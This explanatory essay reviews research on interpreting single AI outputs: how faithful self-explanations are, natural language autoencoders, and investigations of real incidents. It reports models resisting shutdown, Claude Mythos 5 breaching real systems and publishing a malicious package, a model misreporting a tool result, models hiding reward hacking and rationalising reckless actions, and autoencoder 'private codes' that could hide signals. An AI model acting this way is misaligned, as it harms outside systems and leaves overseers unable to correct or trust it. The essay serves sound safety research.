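After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly explained that it had carried the one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such after-the-fact explanations more systematically in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting a cause into a model's own reasoning.

Researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99 percent of the lists included the expected item, here Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7 and 44 percent, which is strong evidence that the inserted text affected the answers.

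The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason as their own:

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Otherwise the models typically invented a more respectable reason, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who deserved a mention. The test is artificial because researchers wrote the reasons, and the strict scoring may have missed some partial admissions. But the gap between the columns suggests that what a model reports depends on both how acceptable the reason sounds and whether it affected the answer.

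Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, with correlations as high as 0.56. They did not test whether changing that direction would make the model disclose the real reason.

### Training a model to predict patching results

Another approach is to train a model on the results of real interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict what patching would do to the original model. These experiments were first released in November 2025.

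In one task, the original model completes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations patched in from "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy receives the prompt, the location of the patch and the new activation, and predicts whether the answer will change and, if so, to what. In a second task, the copy predicts what happens to a multiple-choice answer when a hint such as "Hint: B" is removed from the prompt. A prediction counts as an exact match only if both parts are right.

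| Model making the prediction | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues interpret the difference between the first two rows as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. But this needn't involve anything like self-knowledge. In a related task, where models described the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. If so, the copy's advantage comes partly from reading activations in a familiar format.

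The trained copy still predicts the wrong result for about 36 percent of patches. Running the actual patch takes one pass and gives the true result. Predictions like these could help researchers choose which of many patches to run, but Li and colleagues say that anyone using them in high-stakes cases must check them with more rigorous methods.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The methods so far either rely on what a model writes or ask a trained model a specific question. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that produces a description of an activation without being asked about anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both made from copies of the model under study:

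1. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.

Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the original activation. The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

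FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This first stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the first stage.

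The loss also doesn't include the output of the model under study. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variation unexplained, which could include the part that decided a particular answer. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against a common objection to such methods, that the describing model may just reproduce the nearby text. It used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The autoencoders' descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, which copying the text could not have produced. The describing model might still have inferred the word from traces of the hints in the activation.

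### Editing an explanation to change the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model was already planning its rhyme.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. They then added this difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activation at the end of the line:

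new activation = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when applied at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

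The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of an activation at the end of the formula and adding the resulting difference to the model's activations made odd answers more common. Adding a random direction had less effect.

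Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the reward before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would if it were told in the prompt that even numbers were penalised. On their reading, the activation is causally connected to the choice but could represent the task instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer rather than a belief.

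The weaker reading is safer, because a direction that can steer an answer is not necessarily one the model was using. A useful control would make the same edit in descriptions from an unrelated prompt. If that also produced odd numbers, the effect would come from the word "penalty" and not from anything specific to the original activation. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

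### False descriptions can still score well

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. On ordinary text, about 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's statements about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about specific details. For example, one description correctly identified a text as being about Korean historical records but named a source the text didn't mention. The overall rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

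Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined why training doesn't remove false claims. He took 1,517 specific claims by a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly got worse for only about 2 percent of the claims, though this is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little damage to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend mainly on the description's general subject.

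In small artificial settings where every fact was known, Dingeto also found "private codes", false phrases that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of such codes.

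An experiment in summer 2026 showed that the score may depend little on truth. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started with Claude's usual guesses about what the model was processing, and the other with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. They counted a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Starting text | FVE after initial training | Final FVE | Final share of plausible statements |
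|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small, older model and little training data, and even the ordinary autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The result still shows that a high FVE doesn't guarantee that the statements in a description are true.

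### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that a description can identify an activation without correctly stating what the activation does. Making the descriptions more accurate would not remove this objection. Suppose a description reads: "This activation responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The words "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

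In practice, changing an explanation's wording usually moves the reconstruction a little. The score then depends on whether the new wording moves it closer to the original activation, not on whether the claim about the activation's role is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these statements were about the input text, not about what the activation did.

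Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept that the descriptions need outside support. They advise looking for themes that recur across several tokens rather than relying on single claims, and treating the results as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, at least when they were about the text. Šekrst and Geld consider this good advice for ordinary behaviour, but point out that hidden goals and deception, which are among the main things the tool is meant to find, are the hardest to confirm.

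They suggest reporting claims about an activation's role separately and testing them by intervention. A researcher could edit only the part of the explanation about softening bad news and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives that claim no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model responds as the claim predicts.

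Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested directly whether an autoencoder's descriptions of activations reveal the cause of an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and checked whether the answer changed. A language model then judged, from the description of the activation at that mark, whether the mark had influenced the answer.

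Performance on this test improved only during the first 100 training steps, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the autoencoder clearly helped. By contrast, in their tests of what an activation contains, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, age group or historical period from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the writing itself, for almost every wording of the question.

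Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite earlier work in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. To find out whether an edit would change a single answer, a researcher can make the edit and run the model again.

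## What have investigations of real outputs been able to conclude?

When a model behaves strangely in use or shortly before release, investigators rarely start with a known circuit or a matched pair of prompts. They combine whatever methods they can run in the time available. Their conclusions range from a fairly specific mechanism behind one number to a list of influences on a run of almost 1,900 actions.

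### The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one example, in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

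The researchers used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in text. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and went back to this stored answer instead of using the tool's result. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

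An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the model's own earlier result had the stronger effect. The agreement is useful because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. An autoencoder can produce made-up claims, while a graph can show the wrong size for an effect.

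The strengths in the graph are estimated from gradients, and the published case includes no intervention on the features. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether the model then reports 492. The evidence concerns why the model answered 491 rather than 492, but a user might care more about why it did not mention the conflict. One possible reason is that the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons. Deleting that line and rerunning the prompt would show whether it mattered.

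### An English message answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The Russian reply did not depend on that word, because the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The autoencoder's descriptions also referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared.

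They then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, each with a different reply language. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, starting well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the autoencoder's references to languages were not just random. The model seemed to have inferred from very slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker.

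This pattern led the researchers to suspect a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts in foreign-language conversations into English but left the replies in the original language, a model could learn to guess the user's "real" language and answer in it. They later found training examples of this kind.

Establishing where the habit came from in training requires evidence beyond the activations of a single run, because patching, ablation and attribution graphs all take the model's weights as given. If two different training sets happened to produce identical weights, every experiment on a single run would give the same results for both.

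Training-data attribution tries to supply that evidence by asking how an output would differ if the model had learned from different data. The most direct method is to retrain the model without a suspect set of examples, S:

effect of S = ln P(Russian reply | trained on all data) − ln P(Russian reply | trained without S)

Suppose the model answers a certain English message in Russian 10 percent of the time, and a version retrained without the mistranslated examples does so 0.1 percent of the time. The effect is ln(0.10/0.001) = 4.6. This would be strong evidence that those examples caused the Russian replies. Training is also partly random, so a careful test would repeat both training runs.

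Retraining a large model for every suspicion costs far too much, so researchers often estimate the result with influence functions. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated change in an output score f after removing one example z is

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z with respect to the weights, and ∇f is the gradient of the output score. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the best weights move when the data change slightly. Like attribution patching, the method extrapolates from a very small change, so it can be inaccurate when the real change is large, such as removing thousands of examples at once.

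Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the faulty examples by looking for data that fitted their hypothesis. The examples are a very plausible cause, because training on them would teach the model the behaviour the researchers saw. But the researchers report no retraining test, so their findings do not show that removing the examples would have prevented the behaviour.

In another experiment, researchers knew the origin of a model's odd behavior because they had planted it. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents investigate the cause of the behavior.

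Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later stages. Some agents with an autoencoder identified the underlying cause without any training data. Investigators who have the data can therefore still miss the cause if they search the wrong part of it, and activation readings can help them decide where to look.

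### Did Gemini resist shutdown in order to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have interrupted their work. One interpretation was that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this interpretation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The company's interpretability team ran the investigation but relied on reading the model's written reasoning and editing its prompts.

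The model had to collect a series of maths problems by repeatedly running a command, then submit all its answers. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would shut the machine down. The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command. Trying to save its work or submit early therefore counted as non-compliance, so the results do not measure sabotage alone.

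Whenever the model had received advance notice of a shutdown and still failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. The researchers therefore suspected that it did not know which instruction came first, and they changed the instructions to find out. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes:

| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
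| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The third version also included an instruction to keep running the command, because the model had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the improvement from 84 to 100 percent may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

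These rates support a fairly strong conclusion about single episodes, even without a record of the random draws. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 episodes under the clear instructions, so its true failure rate under them is probably below about 0.3 percent. It would therefore have complied under the clear instructions in almost any episode where it failed under the original ones. The advance notice alone would have prevented at least (93 − 16)/93 = 83 percent of the original failures, because at most 16 percent of episodes could fail both with and without it.

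However, a clear order could stop the behaviour by overriding a wish to finish the task, a weak wish to survive, or both, so its success does not show which of these contributed. The last row of the table is more informative, because a survival drive should still operate once the task is over, yet Gemini complied every time. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but argues that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

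A critic replied under the post that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The critic argued that the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, and that explicit instructions outweighed this reasoning. Safety researchers worry about such reasoning because it would apply to many other goals. One of the investigators answered that they accepted only a narrow version of this explanation, in which the model reasoned that shutdown would stop this particular task. The results did not rule out a general tendency to avoid shutdown, but they gave no reason to assume one.

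Both sides can accept that the unclear instructions affected the model's behavior and that the model was trying to finish its task. They disagree about what to expect in other situations, and experiments in this one environment cannot settle that disagreement.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reported that clearer instructions reduced resistance without ending it, even in a version that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than its own clarified instructions, which produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes per version. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials.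 Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

### What Claude Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

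Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained this mainly as an operational failure. According to this account, Mythos 5 believed the internet it had reached was part of the exercise. The evidence was the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

In September, the company published a much longer study, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the July account should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from its own statements. (By then the company had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which it has studied less closely.)

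In one experiment, investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. They showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

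The gap shows that the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it doesn't measure bias alone. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the issue. The original run also began with a false assurance that there was no internet access, which the model could reasonably give some weight.

The change in the model's answers during the run is harder to defend. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package, although signs that the internet was real kept accumulating. The model also admitted possible harm more often when investigators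 described its answer as a private note, in 27 percent of answers compared with 13 percent.

None of this shows whether a belief that the environment was simulated caused the harmful actions. To test that, investigators edited the transcript at two points to add signs that the environment was real or fake, then let the model continue. Adding signs that it was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of runs whose text mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45 percent.

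If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, this much doubt should have changed its behaviour. When investigators made a stronger edit, adding a line that stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Both results make sense if the behaviour depended on whether the model could still justify continuing on the grounds that the target might be fake. They do not fit the July explanation that the model made an honest mistake about its environment.

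The model's own recent actions also seem to have influenced what it did next. It never stopped without a reminder to stay within the scope of the task. It stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision.

Activation readings added little certainty. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that something was real. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of token positions where the model described the environment as simulated, versus 8.2 percent in comparable text. Anthropic calls this evidence "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

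That caution is justified, because these autoencoders often produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. To estimate the rate of false alarms, they also ran it on ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged 2 of 50. A similar check on runs where the environment really was simulated would make the 19 percent easier to interpret. Even a correct detection would not show that the suspicion had affected what the model did.

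### Different models, different causes

The same kind of editing gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning openly described the company's website as real, so a false belief about a simulation could not be the explanation. Investigators therefore compared evidence that the company was real with evidence that the model had no permission to touch it:

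| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business that had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm message from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

In most of the runs counted in the table, the model only read pages or data. The comparison is still a good example of a contrastive explanation. The lack of a clear prohibition helps explain why the model acted rather than stopped, while uncertainty about whether the company was real does not.

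An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was the only one of the three to stop after recognising a real target. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. But when investigators repeatedly restarted the run from that point and let each new run continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of them.

Recognising the company was still relevant, despite the 5.5 percent figure. The model never stood down when investigators replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stood down when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Evidence of a real company was therefore necessary for stopping in these experiments, but it was rarely enough. In the original run, the model had that evidence and also happened to sample a continuation in which it acted on the evidence.

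These experiments do not show whether such a model would eventually stop. If every stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43 percent. The chance would be lower if a model that continues once is also likely to continue the next time. The experiments did not measure whether this happens, and Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

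The experiments share some limitations. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. Another Claude model invented the tool results in the longer continuations, and language models classified most of the outcomes. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. By that standard, the finding that cues about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour is more reliable than any single percentage.

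### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way but could not identify a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning did occur in training, for example when the model argued that a shortcut obeyed the letter of a rule. But they fell from 3.4 percent of episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0 percent late in it. One would expect an increase if the training had consistently rewarded such reasoning.

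A more specific lead came from faulty computer-use tasks that had no legitimate solution. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website was simulated. The website really was simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. This behaviour also declined during training but remained more common than in most other recent models.

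The strongest evidence comes from changing the training. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same partly trained model, with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. In simulated tests, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

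This experiment supports the claim that more training of this kind would have made biased reasoning less common. Some uncertainty remains because the released model's training had also added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The experiment cannot establish that the missing tasks caused the July incident, because it measured a tendency across 12 artificial scenarios and Anthropic did not test whether the retrained version would have acted differently in that transcript.

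METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks from September and could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, and its other recent work on Anthropic does not supply them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research.

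METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's assessment makes some progress on the first aim but much less on the second.

### Which evidence should investigators trust?

Anthropic corrected an account that had relied too heavily on the model's statements. It says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Resampling and activation readings depend more on technical choices and leave more room for interpretation.

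Experience supports starting with the model's written reasoning, since it covers the whole run and often suggests what to test. It gives weaker support for using that reasoning to settle a dispute about causes. Anthropic's own experiments show that the reasoning can be very misleading. When one of the company's automated monitors had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

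Follow-up questions have similar problems. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When investigators asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The second answer was more accurate, but the question may have prompted a new judgment rather than a report of what the model had represented during the run.

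The edited reruns support the more specific causal conclusions in both the Gemini and Claude investigations. This evidence does not depend on the model being able to report what caused its output, but the investigators still needed its written reasoning to decide which changes to try.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a similar approach. In this December 2025 essay, the company's interpretability team explained why it had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now prefers to work on concrete problems where it can measure success. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning or steering its activations, and trying more complex ones only when these fail.

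*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* draws partly on its team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the team's time in 2024. The researchers improved technical scores such as reconstruction error without learning much about whether the tools were useful. They had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

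The main example of success in Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda points out that this simple intervention worked better than more complex methods.

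*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability always has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, research will survive by scoring well rather than by producing understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind essay similarly argued that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity rather than a plan to solve a particular problem.

The best method for explaining a single output depends on the question. Prompt edits were enough to show that unclear instructions made Gemini fail to comply, and an attribution graph would probably have added little. In the 491 case, prompt edits could show whether the line about hidden tool outputs mattered, but not that the model had worked out its answer before it called the tool.
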